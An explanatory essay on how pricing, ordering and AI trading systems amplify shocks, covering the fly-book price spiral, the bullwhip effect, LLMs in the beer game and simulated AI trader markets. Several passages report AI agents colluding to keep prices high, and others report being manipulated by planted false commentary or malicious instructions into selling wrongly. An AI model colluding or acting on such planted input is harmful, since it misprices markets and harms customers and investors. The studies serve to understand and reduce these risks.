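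In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that AI trading agents could collude and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). Later that month, the committee assessed what might happen when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

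In December 2025, scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, also listed uniform models, speed and reliance on past data among the ways AI could make crises worse. EU rules already require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once. Such a control could have limited the damage at a firm like Knight.

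Halting only AI agents would be riskier if they placed many of the market's buy orders, because switching them off could then have the same effect as the market makers' pauses in 2010. Halting everyone avoids this because buying and selling stop together, and the exchange doesn't need to know which orders come from AI. But somebody still has to be ready to buy when the market reopens. If firms have replaced most of their human traders, too few may be left to do this.

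### Which measures reduce simultaneous selling

An emergency stop acts after the selling has begun. Kohli used a simulation to compare measures that might prevent much of it. In the simulated market, automated advisers managed 5% of all shares for ordinary investors, and price movements were based on records of 20 large American companies between 1990 and 2022. The advisers followed fixed rules and were not language models. Some sold part of a client's shares when prices became more volatile, and some did so when the client had lost more than 15%. Kohli calculated how much each measure changed the worst 1% of five-day price moves caused by the advisers' own trading.

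| Measure | Change in the size of the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers instead of one dominant provider | about 0% |
| Random variation in each adviser's opinions | 0% to +12% |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| Varying the settings of the risk rules | −52% |
| Limiting the advisers' total trading on heavy days | −27% to −59% |
| The last three measures together | −63% |

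Using more providers had no effect because the providers' opinions mostly concerned which shares were better than others, and acting on such opinions moves money from one share to another. The risk rules, however, made advisers sell all kinds of shares at once, and two advisers with different AI models but the same risk rule still sold together. When the rules' settings vary, one adviser sells after a small rise in volatility and another only after a larger one, so their sales don't all reach the market on the same day. The strictest trading limit worked well on its own but applied on more than half of all days. A looser limit, which Kohli combined with the other two measures, applied on fewer than 1% of days.

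*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) recommends varied models as well as limits on trades before they reach the market, but it is concerned with a different danger, in which an attacker sends the same malicious instruction or false data to every agent that uses a shared model. Kohli's results also support using varied models against that danger. In his simulation, false bad news that affected only one provider lowered share prices by about 1% if the provider served 80% of clients, and by 0.2% if it served 10%. Varied models help to contain a fault in one of them, as the variety among trading firms contained Knight's. They do not help much when every adviser correctly detects the same fall in prices and has the same rule for responding to it.

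Feedback played a small part in the simulation. Even when Kohli gave every adviser a risk rule and made price falls proportional to sales, he estimated a feedback gain of only about 0.06, which would enlarge a shock by about 6%. Most of the damage came from advisers selling at the same time in response to the same signal, as in the correlated failures of the previous section. The feedback may have been weak partly because the model runs in daily steps and cannot reproduce a loop that finishes in minutes.

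When Kohli replayed the 2020 market crash with advisers managing 10% of all shares, the advisers deepened the crash by about 8.6 percentage points. With the three measures, they deepened it by about 2.5 points, though the uncertainty was as large as that estimate. In the slower decline of 2008, the advisers did not deepen the final low, because they sold early and started buying again before prices reached the bottom.

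Kohli worked alone, and too few real advisers of this kind exist yet to check his results. His model also leaves out investors who would buy after a forced sale or sell ahead of one. His ranking of the measures is probably more reliable than the percentages, since the combination reduced the worst falls by 59–70% under all 14 alternative sets of assumptions he tried. The ranking also fits the mutual fund company's experience. It once sold 75,000 contracts over more than five hours without causing a crash, but when it sold that many in 20 minutes, the market crashed.

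## Pricing and ordering software that amplifies its own errors

Programs can drive each other to extremes even in a slow market. In the spring of 2011, two booksellers on Amazon let software set the price of *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 book on developmental biology. The price rose about once a day and eventually passed $23 million.

### A $23 million book about flies

The biologist Michael Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, described how a colleague went online to buy a copy for their laboratory. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Eisen thought it was a joke, but he kept checking the page until he had worked out both sellers' rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Each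 full round therefore multiplied the price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

Each rule makes sense by itself. Profnath presumably had the book and wanted to be the cheapest by a few cents. Eisen's best guess is that bordeebook did not have the book, but hoped its excellent customer rating would lead someone to pay extra. It would then buy profnath's copy and send it on. To make a profit, it had to keep its price well above profnath's.

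Each round multiplies the price by 1.268, so the feedback gain, in the terms used for the Flash Crash, is above 1. At that rate, a price that starts at $100 passes $1,000 after 10 rounds, $1 million after 39 and $23 million after 52, or about seven and a half weeks at one round a day. Neither program had a rule to stop the increases. The price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's program followed it down to $134.97.

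A person setting the price by hand would have seen, without knowing anything about the rival's software, that a new copy cost nearly 49,000 times as much as a used one. Eisen remarked that the programs had no built-in "sanity check", and a very simple one would have been enough. For example, the software could have required approval to list a new book at more than ten times the price of the cheapest used copy. Starting from $100, the price would have triggered this rule in the sixth round, at about $416.

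### Goods for a penny

The same arithmetic works downwards. If two sellers each undercut the other by 1%, the price falls by about 2% a round, and an item that starts at £10 reaches a penny after about 340 rounds. This takes most of a year at one round a day, so somebody will probably notice, but less than an hour at one round every ten seconds.

On 12 December 2014, thousands of items on Amazon's British site dropped to a penny between 7 and 8 p.m. The sellers all used RepricerExpress, a program that automatically keeps prices competitive. Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) described a self-reinforcing loop, and INSEAD Knowledge's *How pricing automation impacting e-commerce* also blamed a rule that slightly undercut competitors' prices. But Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing* pointed out that the software was supposed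 to stop at a minimum price set by the seller, and that this safeguard had somehow failed.

An ordinary software fault seems the more likely explanation for most of the items. A price spiral needs a rival who keeps undercutting the same item, and it is unlikely that so many different goods had such a rival and all reached their lowest price within the same hour. In either case, a working minimum price would have prevented nearly all the harm.

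The harm was greater than with the fly book because people buy underpriced goods. A seller whose prices spiral upward loses a few sales, but a downward spiral can sell off the entire stock before anyone notices. The owner of one video games retailer told Channel 4 News, in *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014), that his company had already shipped goods worth £10,990.78. Fortune reported losses of up to $30,000. Business Insider's *Up To 75 Million Items Were Slashed To 1p* (2014) reported that about 2,000 sellers were affected, although the 75 million figure came from FeedVisor, which sells competing software. Bold (2014) reported the head of RepricerExpress as saying that restoring the prices took a few more hours and that Amazon had cancelled the vast majority of orders.

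Cancelling orders was an effective fallback here because most of the goods had not left the warehouse. It would be much less useful for something people consume immediately, such as electricity or a taxi ride.

### When pricing programs settle on a high price

People often discuss these spirals together with *algorithmic collusion*, in which pricing programs learn to keep prices high without agreement between their owners. In the best-known demonstration, published in 2020, the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello simulated a market in which two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. Ordinary competition would lead to a price of about 1.47, while a monopolist owning both firms would charge about 1.92. Each firm's program started with no knowledge of the market and learned by trial and error which prices earned the most, given the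 prices charged in the previous round.

After hundreds of thousands of rounds, the programs typically earned 70–90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made. The economists then forced one program to cut its price for one round. The other cut its price too, which made the first cut unprofitable, and both prices returned to their earlier level over the next several rounds.

The disturbance died out, so the feedback gain in this market was below 1. Collusion of this kind harms customers every day, but it is stable, and it needs a different remedy from runaway prices. A limit of ten times the normal price would have stopped the fly book's price from spiraling, but it would do nothing about a price that is 20% too high. Evidence that pricing programs collude is therefore not evidence that they are likely to break down together.

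### How a small change in sales becomes a large change in orders

Ordering software can produce large swings in orders even if every program in the chain has sensible limits and no two firms compete. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) analyses the *bullwhip effect*, in which orders vary more than sales and the variation grows at each step from the shop back to the factory. Executives at Procter & Gamble coined the name after examining orders for Pampers. Babies use nappies at a steady rate, but distributors' orders fluctuated far more than sales to parents could explain.

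Suppose the station sandwich shop also sells 100 bottles of water a week. Deliveries take two weeks, so the shop's software has a target of two weeks' expected sales, in stock or on order. It forecasts weekly sales by averaging sales over the last four weeks. In a normal week the forecast is 100, the target is 200, and the software orders 100 bottles to replace the 100 sold.

One hot week, the shop sells 120 bottles instead of the usual 100. The average rises to 105 and the target to 210, so the software orders 130 bottles: 120 to replace those sold and 10 to reach the new target. Sales then return to 100. Four weeks after the large order, the hot week drops out of the average, the target falls back to 200 and the software orders only 90. A rise of 20 in sales has made orders rise by 30 and later fall to 10 below their usual level.

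In general, if the lead time is L weeks and the software averages the last p weeks,

order = (1 + L/p) × latest week's sales − (L/p) × sales p weeks earlier

If sales in different weeks are unrelated, the variances add:

variance of orders ÷ variance of sales = (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

With L = 2 and p = 4, this is 2.5. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000) derived this expression as a lower bound in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*. It is exact if the target is a multiple of the forecast, as in the example. A shop that also changes its safety stock when sales become less regular will order at least as erratically.

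### Four firms in a row

The wholesaler who supplies the water sees only the shop's orders. If its software follows the same rule, it treats the order for 130 bottles as news about demand and orders 145. The distributor then orders about 168 and the factory plans to make 201, twice the normal amount, because of 20 thirsty passengers. Four weeks later the rule tells the factory to make less than nothing. (The formula assumes that firms can return unwanted stock free of charge. Chen, Drezner and colleagues report in *The Bullwhip Effect* that this assumption made little difference in simulations.)

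Over four stages the bound on the variance is

2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 ≈ 39

In this particular example the exact figure is about 83, because the wholesaler reacts both to the shop's large order and to the small one that follows it. If every firm can see what passengers buy and bases its forecast on that, only the total lead time of eight weeks matters, and the bound is

1 + 2 × 8/4 + 2 × 8²/4² = 13

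With shared sales data, the factory would respond to the hot week by making 60 extra bottles instead of 101. Some amplification remains because the factory still has to plan for a long pipeline.

Firms can also reduce the effect by responding more slowly. With a 12-week average, the variance grows by a factor of only 1.39 per stage. If the shop never changes its target, it orders what it sold, and there is no bullwhip effect. But if a new office opens nearby and sales rise permanently from 100 to 200, a shop with a fixed target of 200 will keep running short. A 12-week average takes 12 weeks to catch up, and a four-week average takes four. A rule that responds quickly to a lasting change also overreacts to a single odd week, and the software cannot distinguish the two until more weeks have passed.

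The sandwich program that ignored the rival kiosk did harm because it failed to update, but brittle software can also do harm when it does update. The ordering software updates every week, and those updates cause the swings. It has no way to find out why sales went up, whereas a shopkeeper would know that it had been hot.

### How large the effect is in practice

Real companies amplify swings in demand much less than the formula suggests. Bray and Mendelson examined 4,689 public American companies between 1974 and 2008 and found the bullwhip effect in about two-thirds of them, so it is common but not universal. The average amplification was 15.8% of the variability in demand, compared with 150% in the example, and the median was 6.7%. Part of the difference probably comes from the data, because quarterly figures for a whole company average out much of the weekly variation in single products.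 Many firms also spread production evenly or phone customers about strange orders, which the model leaves out.

Orders can also vary more than customer demand for reasons other than forecasting. Lee and colleagues started from an idealised firm that keeps a fixed stock target, faces steady demand and prices, can always get supplies and pays nothing extra to place an order. Such a firm passes on customers' demand unchanged. They then dropped these conditions one at a time. If each order has a fixed cost, firms save up their needs and order in large batches. If prices vary, firms stock up during discounts and order little afterwards. If firms expect a shortage, they ask for more than they need, because suppliers often share out scarce goods in proportion to orders. For example, if a supplier can fill only half of each order, a customer who needs 100 units will order 200, and the supplier may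 conclude that demand has doubled.

Everyone in these models acts sensibly, which was the main point of the paper. The management scholar John Sterman had explained the effect differently in 1989, after studying people playing a supply-chain game. He found that players tended to forget about goods they had ordered but not yet received, so they ordered them again. Lee and colleagues accepted that this played a part in the game, but argued that rational players with little information about demand could produce the effect too.

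Later experiments suggest that both are right. Croson and Donohue (2003), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, tested people in a simple four-stage supply chain. They removed causes such as batching, changing prices and uncertainty about the pattern of demand, but the effect persisted, and players still gave too little weight to goods already on order. Software can easily avoid this human mistake by keeping an exact count of those goods, but an exact count does not remove the rational causes.

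### Cisco's unwanted parts

In May 2001 Cisco, which makes networking equipment, wrote off $2.25 billion of inventory, much of it parts for products nobody wanted anymore. A year earlier it had been unable to meet demand. Customers who feared a long wait had placed duplicate orders with other vendors, intending to cancel the rest once one of them delivered. To avoid running short again, Cisco had also promised its suppliers that it would buy large quantities of parts. Then many telephone and internet companies lost their funding, the duplicate orders disappeared along with the real ones, and Cisco's sales fell by about 30% from one quarter to the next.

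Cisco was famous at the time for information systems that gave managers figures on orders almost immediately. Those systems seem to have counted orders correctly, but orders had become a poor measure of what customers would eventually pay for, and the company's forecasts rested on a decade of almost uninterrupted growth. The software contributed to the loss by projecting that growth forward. Customers' incentive to order twice and management's decision to commit to so many parts were probably more important. Part of the loss would have occurred anyway, because few people predicted how sharply spending on networks would fall.

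### Nike's planning software

Nike's trouble in the same period was closer to a plain software failure. In June 2000 it began using a demand-planning program from i2 Technologies to decide which shoes its factories should make. The program ordered too many of some slow-selling models and too few Air Jordans. Some orders also went to factories twice, once from the new program and once from an older system. Nike announced in February 2001 that the problems would cost it about $100 million in sales that quarter.

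The software was slow and did not work well with Nike's other systems. But i2 replied that Nike had altered the program heavily and had not followed its advice on how to introduce it. Nike's managers had also started using it before the planners had enough training to recognise bad output. It is hard to apportion the blame, since each company had an obvious reason to accuse the other. Customers' incentives played little part, though they had mattered a great deal at Cisco.

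The error took months to show because shoe factories need orders well in advance. Zillow similarly had to wait months to learn whether it had overpaid for a house. Nike's error did not spread far, because shoe shops could sell other brands and other manufacturers used other plans. In that respect, Nike's loss was more like Knight Capital's than like the Flash Crash. Nike later moved much of its short-term shoe planning to a system that relied more on actual orders and less on predictions.

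### Orders during and after the pandemic

The panic buying of March 2020 misled forecasting programs, as described earlier, but the longer disruption was due more to how firms ordered. Carmakers expected a long slump and cancelled their orders for computer chips in the spring. Chipmakers gave the capacity to manufacturers of laptops and phones, which people working from home were buying in large numbers. When car sales recovered within months, the carmakers had to wait behind these other customers. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated in September 2021 that the shortage would lose the industry 7.7 million cars of production and $210 billion in revenue that year.

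Waiting times for chips roughly doubled, which would have made the swings worse even without panic. In the formula, raising L from 2 to 4 while p stays at 4 doubles the amplification at each stage from 2.5 to 5. A shortage can therefore increase the feedback that produces further shortages, much as each sale did more damage in 2010 once buyers had left. Many firms also ordered more chips than they needed, as Cisco's customers had done, so chipmakers could not tell how much of the demand was real.

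The excess appeared in 2022. American shops had ordered heavily during the delays, and the goods arrived as customers were returning to restaurants and travel. Target's inventory that spring was 43% higher than a year earlier. In June the company said it would cut prices and cancel orders, and its profit in the following quarter fell by about 90%.

Software was probably a minor cause of all this. Factories had closed, ports were congested, and government payments had increased what people could spend. Managers decided to cancel chip orders, and the incentive to over-order in a shortage exists whether a person or a program places the orders. Automated ordering may have made matters worse by projecting the unusual sales of 2020 and 2021 forward, but it is hard to find evidence that human buyers would have acted differently on the same figures.

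### Language models in the beer game

Sterman studied people playing the *beer distribution game*, which management schools have used for decades. Four players act as a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how much beer to order from the next one up. The players cannot talk to each other, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and goods take about two weeks to arrive. In the usual version, customers buy 4 units a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week afterwards. Players pay for unsold stock and for orders they cannot fill. Sterman found that human teams' costs averaged about ten times those of a good ordering rule.

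In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues replaced all four players with copies of a language model and compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students. They ran each model 30 times on the same 25-week game.

| Model in all four positions | Average cost | Cost of the worst run |
|---|---|---|
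| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B after extra training on the game | 952 | 1,353 |

Without special help, Qwen-3 had costs 77% lower than the student teams, and GPT-5 mini had costs 33% lower. With better instructions, shared information and a spending limit, the best system's costs were 80% lower. GPT-4o mini, an older model, had about twice the students' costs.

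The paper gives no average for the students, but these percentages imply one between 5,900 and 6,900. GPT-5 mini's worst run therefore cost considerably more than a typical student team's, although its average was lower. A company that judged the model by its average cost would not discover this risk until a bad year.

Long and colleagues call the underlying problem *agent bullwhip*. Language models do not always give the same answer to the same question, so the retailer's orders differed slightly between runs even though customers bought the same amounts. The differences grew at each stage up the chain and from week to week. They also appeared when the researchers kept customer demand at 4 units throughout. An ordinary bullwhip effect starts with a change in sales, but here the models' inconsistency was enough to cause one.

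Long and colleagues tried asking the model 10 or 100 times for each decision and taking the most common answer, but this hardly helped. If the inconsistency had been random noise, voting should have removed most of it. They concluded that the models had no stable ordering policy and made systematic mistakes, such as overreacting to unfilled orders and neglecting goods already on the way. Sterman saw the second mistake in people. Averaging cannot reduce it, because all 100 answers come from the same model and share it.

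Newer models may have partly overcome this. *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, an earlier article by Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues on the same project, reports that the reasoning models often ordered up to a target level of stock, while older models could not give a coherent reason for their orders. All of the models in the table are small or more than a year old, so the table is better evidence that the problem exists than of how severe it would be with today's best systems.

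### An experiment in which people won

A June 2026 test had the opposite result. *AI agents simulated a supply chain and lost to humans*, published by the software company Happily.ai, compared four AI teams with two human teams. Claude Opus 4.8 designed the run, but a smaller and faster model made the weekly decisions. Over 32 weeks, the AI teams' costs averaged 4,709, or 2.6 times the human average of 1,814. A chain in which every firm passed on the orders it received would have cost 1,472.

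The costs came from orders that grew at each step up the supply chain, although customers never bought more than 8 units a week. The largest order each AI placed averaged 16 units for retailers, 32 for wholesalers, 54 for distributors and 59 for factories. Among the human teams, that average rose only from 9 to 18. One AI factory ordered 80 units in a week, ten times what customers were buying.

This was one uncontrolled run, and Happily.ai had some interest in the result because it sells a product meant to improve communication between employees. Some of the human players had played before. The model did not remember its strategy from week to week, a severe handicap in a game where the main skill is remembering what one has already ordered. The company acknowledged that a different prompt or a reasoning model might have done much better.

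The two studies set different costs for the game, so their totals are not comparable, but the skill of the human players may explain much of the disagreement. Happily.ai's human teams finished only 23% above the steady-ordering benchmark, which is far better than people usually do. The inexperienced students in the other study were easier to beat. Neither study compares agents with planners who have already been through a shortage, which is the comparison a company replacing its planners with agents would want.

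### Making the agents steadier

Several measures made the models' orders less erratic. When Long and colleagues told every agent what customers had bought that week, costs fell by 7% for Qwen-3, 18% for GPT-5 mini and 25% for Llama 4 Maverick, which is consistent with Chen and colleagues' formula. But the stronger models did worse when they also received five weeks of past demand with an analysis of its volatility, and details of stock levels often made the swings in orders larger. In *Socratic Iterative Reasoning*, Boussioux, Chen and colleagues (2025) reduced GPT-4o's costs and the variability of its orders by having people guide the design of its instructions. The gains were largest for the distributor and the manufacturer.

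Long and colleagues got the best results from the extra training in the last row of the table, in which one shared model played many simulated games and learned from all four positions. In later tests, no order reached 100 units, and average costs fell by 40%. When they trained a separate model for each position on that position's costs alone, the chain did worse than with no extra training. Real supply chains are closer to this second arrangement, because the shop, the wholesaler and the factory usually belong to different companies that do not share their accounts. If each company improves its own agent, the whole chain may become less stable, and no company would see this in its own tests.

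Firms that cannot train a shared model can at least limit what their agents spend. In the experiment, a limit of twice total customer demand prevented the panic orders that follow a stockout. Long and colleagues report that it reduced Qwen-3's average cost by 22% and the cost of its worst run by 45%, but elsewhere in the paper they give the reduction in average cost as only 3%. For Llama 4 Maverick, the saving was 41%.

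The limit worked because the researchers knew in advance how much customers would buy, whereas a company has to set it from past sales. If a hospital supplier's agent may spend at most twice last year's mask budget, the limit that prevents an absurd order in an ordinary year will also block the right order in a year when hospitals need five times as many masks as usual.

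## Whether more adaptable systems would be less fragile

A human buyer at the hospital supplier would know why hospitals suddenly wanted more masks and would ask for a larger budget. An AI agent that could work this out would not need such a crude spending limit, so adaptability seems likely to make individual systems less brittle. The size of a disruption also depends on how many systems err together and what their errors set off, and it is less clear that adaptability would help with those.

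### Error, correlation and coupling

Fragility has three parts: the size of each system's error when conditions shift (s), the correlation between different systems' errors (r), and the coupling that passes the effects on. Where the coupling is a feedback loop, its strength is the gain (g). When many systems act at once, the unshared parts of their errors mostly cancel, which leaves a typical average error of s × √r. Feedback then enlarges it:

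typical disruption ≈ s × √r ÷ (1 − g)

Suppose s is 10%, r is 0.25 and g is 0.5. The typical disruption is 10% × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 10%. Suppose firms then replace these systems with more adaptable ones, which halves s to 5%, but the new systems resemble each other more, so r rises to 0.64. The disruption falls slightly, to 5% × 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 8%. If the new systems also react more strongly to one another, so that g rises to 0.75, the disruption is 5% × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 = 16%, which is worse than at the start even though each system is twice as accurate.

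The formula is only a rough guide because it does not cover coupling without feedback, as when a supplier's failure stops its customers, and because all three quantities can change during a crisis.

### Ashby's law and improvisation

The best general argument that adaptability helps comes from W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication. His *law of requisite variety*, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), is roughly that a regulator can keep an outcome the same only if it has as many responses as there are disturbances.

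Suppose the temperature outside a house can be any whole number from 10°C to 18°C, and the heater has three settings, which add 2, 5 or 8 degrees. The best the owner can do is to keep the house between 18°C and 20°C. Three different indoor temperatures remain, because

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses = 9 ÷ 3 = 3

A heater with nine settings, which add from 2 to 10 degrees, can always keep the house at 20°C. The rule applies when repeating any one response would lead to different outcomes for different disturbances, as leaving the heater on any one setting does.

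A system with a fixed list of responses will sooner or later meet a disturbance the list doesn't cover, whereas an adaptable system can work out a new response. People have done this in emergencies nobody had planned for. In July 1989, an engine on United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the aircraft's control surfaces. The crew had no procedure for this because the designers had thought it practically impossible. With help from an off-duty instructor, they steered by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing.

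Improvisation can also loosen tight coupling. In February 1997 a fire destroyed the factory that made nearly all of Toyota's brake valves. Toyota kept very few in stock, so its assembly lines soon stopped. Dozens of other firms, including the sewing machine maker Brother, then worked out how to make the valves with the tools they had, and production was close to normal little more than a week after the fire. Dozens of firms with different equipment were much more useful to Toyota than one adaptable firm would have been.

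These cases are famous because the improvisation worked. Human judgement made things worse at Three Mile Island, where operators cut back the cooling, and at Knight Capital, where staff removed the working software. Ashby's law gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for control, since nine heater settings don't help if the thermometer is wrong. The law also concerns only one regulator at a time. If every household in a city turns its heater to the top setting on the same cold night, each has chosen correctly, but together they may overload the power grid.

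### Whether better models trade more alike

More accurate language models tend to make more similar mistakes on multiple-choice questions, as described earlier. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar pattern in trading decisions. One of them, Andrew Lo, had studied the quantitative funds' losses of 2007.

They divided each model's order into two parts:

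order = λ × (true value − price) + remainder

Suppose a share worth $120 trades at $100, and a model usually buys 1.2 shares for every dollar of underpricing. The first part of its order is 24 shares. If it buys 30, the remainder is 6 shares, which it may have bought because the price had been rising or analysts had praised the company. As with the sandwich forecasts, averaging over more traders does not remove whatever their remainders have in common.

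Seven language models each responded five times to 64 scenarios, which varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. Ross and colleagues averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, subtracted its usual response to the gap, and calculated the correlation between the remainders for all 21 pairs of models. Pairs with higher general capability had more similar remainders, whether the researchers measured capability by MMLU-Pro, an exam in knowledge and reasoning, or by votes in the Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers. Capability and shared provider together accounted for 58% of the variation in similarity between pairs when capability was measured by the exam, and about 47% when it was measured by the votes.

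Having the same provider made no significant difference. If that is right, a regulator who requires banks to use models from several companies may get less diversity than expected. Averaging such models, however many there are, would reduce the variance of the remainder from 0.021 to no less than about 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48.

This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Each model appears in six pairs, so the 21 pairs are not independent observations, and the statistical tests probably overstate the certainty of the result. One or two weak models could also produce much of the trend. A model that answers almost at random will correlate weakly with every other model, so replacing it with a competent one raises the correlation without adding any shared flaw.

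The remainder includes each model's reaction to the analysts' views, so it is not the same as an error. Good traders may have sound reasons to react to the same report in the same way. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a correlated reaction can still destabilise a market. Exams like MMLU-Pro also largely test learned skill, so the study shows less about what would happen if models became more adaptable while their knowledge stayed the same.

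### Sound information and shared misinformation

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in a single share for 100 rounds. Its true value was $100 at first, rose to $120 in round 33 and fell to $90 in round 66. Some traders were copies of a language model, each given recent prices, its own cash and holdings, and a slightly inaccurate signal of the true value. The others bought and sold at random. The researchers varied the proportion of AI traders and ran each combination five times.

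As AI traders replaced random ones, the price stayed closer to the true value. The three models differed mainly in how strongly they reacted to a gap between the two, and the most cautious model left the largest error.

In a second experiment, every AI trader also read eight pieces of market commentary each round. In one version, the commentary was generic and had no consistent direction, and the AI traders still priced the share better than random traders did. In the other, all eight pieces claimed that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and told the traders to use a lower figure.

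Suppose a share worth $120 trades at $100. A trader that believes the commentary will value it at only $92–96 and sell when it should buy. When all the traders were AI models, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders, who knew nothing but were not all wrong in the same direction.

| Model | Shares ordered per $1 of mispricing | Average pricing error with sound information | Orders in the right direction with misleading commentary |
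|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 1.51 | $1.33 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | $1.69 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | $2.10 | 42% |

With the generic commentary, all three models moved the price in the right direction every time they traded. Sonnet was the most capable by both general measures but did worst in both experiments. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and Sonnet's volatility rose less than the others' when the commentary was misleading.

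The experiment shows that shared false information can turn stabilising traders into destabilising ones, but not that better models cause this. Each simulated market contained copies of only one model, so the traders would have been highly correlated whether the model was strong or weak. The researchers did not test a market with several different models, where the correlations from their first experiment would have mattered.

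The misleading commentary was also an extreme case. It directly told the traders to distrust the true signal, it never changed direction, and nobody in the market had a better source. The traders could not easily have detected the deception from prices, because their own selling made prices agree with the commentary. Real markets have many assets, and some investors can visit a company or read its accounts. The researchers describe their market as simplified, and they ran each combination only three times in this experiment.

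They recommend that regulators test how populations of models behave together, as well as testing each model separately. The results support this, since any one of these models, tested alone with sound information, would have traded well.

### A run on an investment fund

Trading on a known value is fairly easy. It is harder to decide what to do when the right choice depends on what others will do, as in a bank run. *Ex Machina*, a 2026 European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, puts AI investors in that situation.

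In the simulated fund, each investor chooses whether to withdraw early or stay. Suppose 100 investors each have $1 in a fund whose assets fetch 80 cents on the dollar if the manager sells them in a hurry. If 50 investors withdraw $1 each, the fund must sell assets worth $62.50 to pay them. That leaves $37.50 for the other 50, or 75 cents each. An investor who expects many others to withdraw therefore has a reason to withdraw first, even if the fund's investments are sound.

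The researchers compared language models with *Q-learning* programs, which learn by trial and error which action has paid best. Both kinds withdrew when the fund's prospects were very poor and stayed when they were very good. For prospects in between, theory allows two stable outcomes, in which everyone stays or everyone leaves. The Q-learning programs settled on a sharp cut-off, so they all did the same thing. Even with identical instructions, the language models made different predictions about one another, and only some withdrew.

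The Q-learning programs did worse when the researchers added a risk that the fund's investment would fail completely. The average return was unchanged, so an investor who cared only about averages should have behaved as before. The language models behaved this way, but the Q-learning programs withdrew too often, even from sound funds. The researchers attribute this to the *hot stove effect*, in which a learner stops trying an option after one bad result.

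Suppose staying pays 10 nine times in ten and nothing otherwise, while withdrawing always pays 8. Staying is better, with an average of 9. A program keeps a score for each action and moves it a fifth of the way towards the latest result. If its score for staying is 9 when the investment fails, the new score is

9 + 0.2 × (0 − 9) = 7.2

This is below 8, so the program withdraws next time. While it keeps withdrawing, it doesn't learn what staying would have paid, so its score for staying remains too low. The ECB's summary of the work, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), describes the result as "extreme bank run-like dynamics".

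This is good evidence for one benefit of adaptability. A Q-learning program changes its behaviour only by repeating what has worked, whereas the language models could reason about a risk before experiencing it. But their disagreement makes withdrawals harder to plan for. A fund manager who knows that all investors will stay until prospects fall below a certain level, and then all leave, can at least watch for that level. It is harder to decide how much cash to keep if a third of investors may leave one day and two-thirds the next.

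The language models became more consistent when each received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's prospects. An investor with a pessimistic estimate can infer that others probably have pessimistic estimates too and are likely to leave. So copies of the same model may agree in one situation and disagree in another. This probably explains why Anand and colleagues emphasise variety while Ross and colleagues emphasise similarity. The traders in the simulated share market had a value to act on, whereas the fund's investors often had only guesses about each other.

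### Following other traders

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee tested whether language models herd, meaning that they follow other traders and ignore their own information. They repeated classic laboratory experiments with language models in place of people. Participants trade in turn, and each gets a private clue about what an asset is worth and sees what earlier traders did. The language models made more rational decisions than people had and relied mainly on their private clues, which should make bubbles less likely.

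When Hansen and Lee explicitly told the models to maximise profit, the models could be induced to herd when that was the profitable choice. A trading firm would presumably give the same instruction. Such herding makes sense for each trader, because a long series of purchases is evidence that an asset is good, but it still means that many traders buy or sell together.

Other experiments also found that language models trade more calmly than people. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), prices mostly stayed near their true value in a type of market where human traders tend to produce bubbles and crashes, though a few models produced mild bubbles. But *Machine Spirits* (2026) warns that such results may reflect the limited variety of agents in the experiments, and found that behavior varies widely between models. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that language models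 show some of the same patterns as human investors, but act on their forecasts more directly. If thousands of agents share a forecast that prices will fall, and none hesitates as a person might, they will all sell on the same day.

### When systems learn from one another

The programs in the Flash Crash followed the same rules all day. Learning systems pose a different danger because they change their behaviour in response to one another, so a test of how they interact may be out of date within months.

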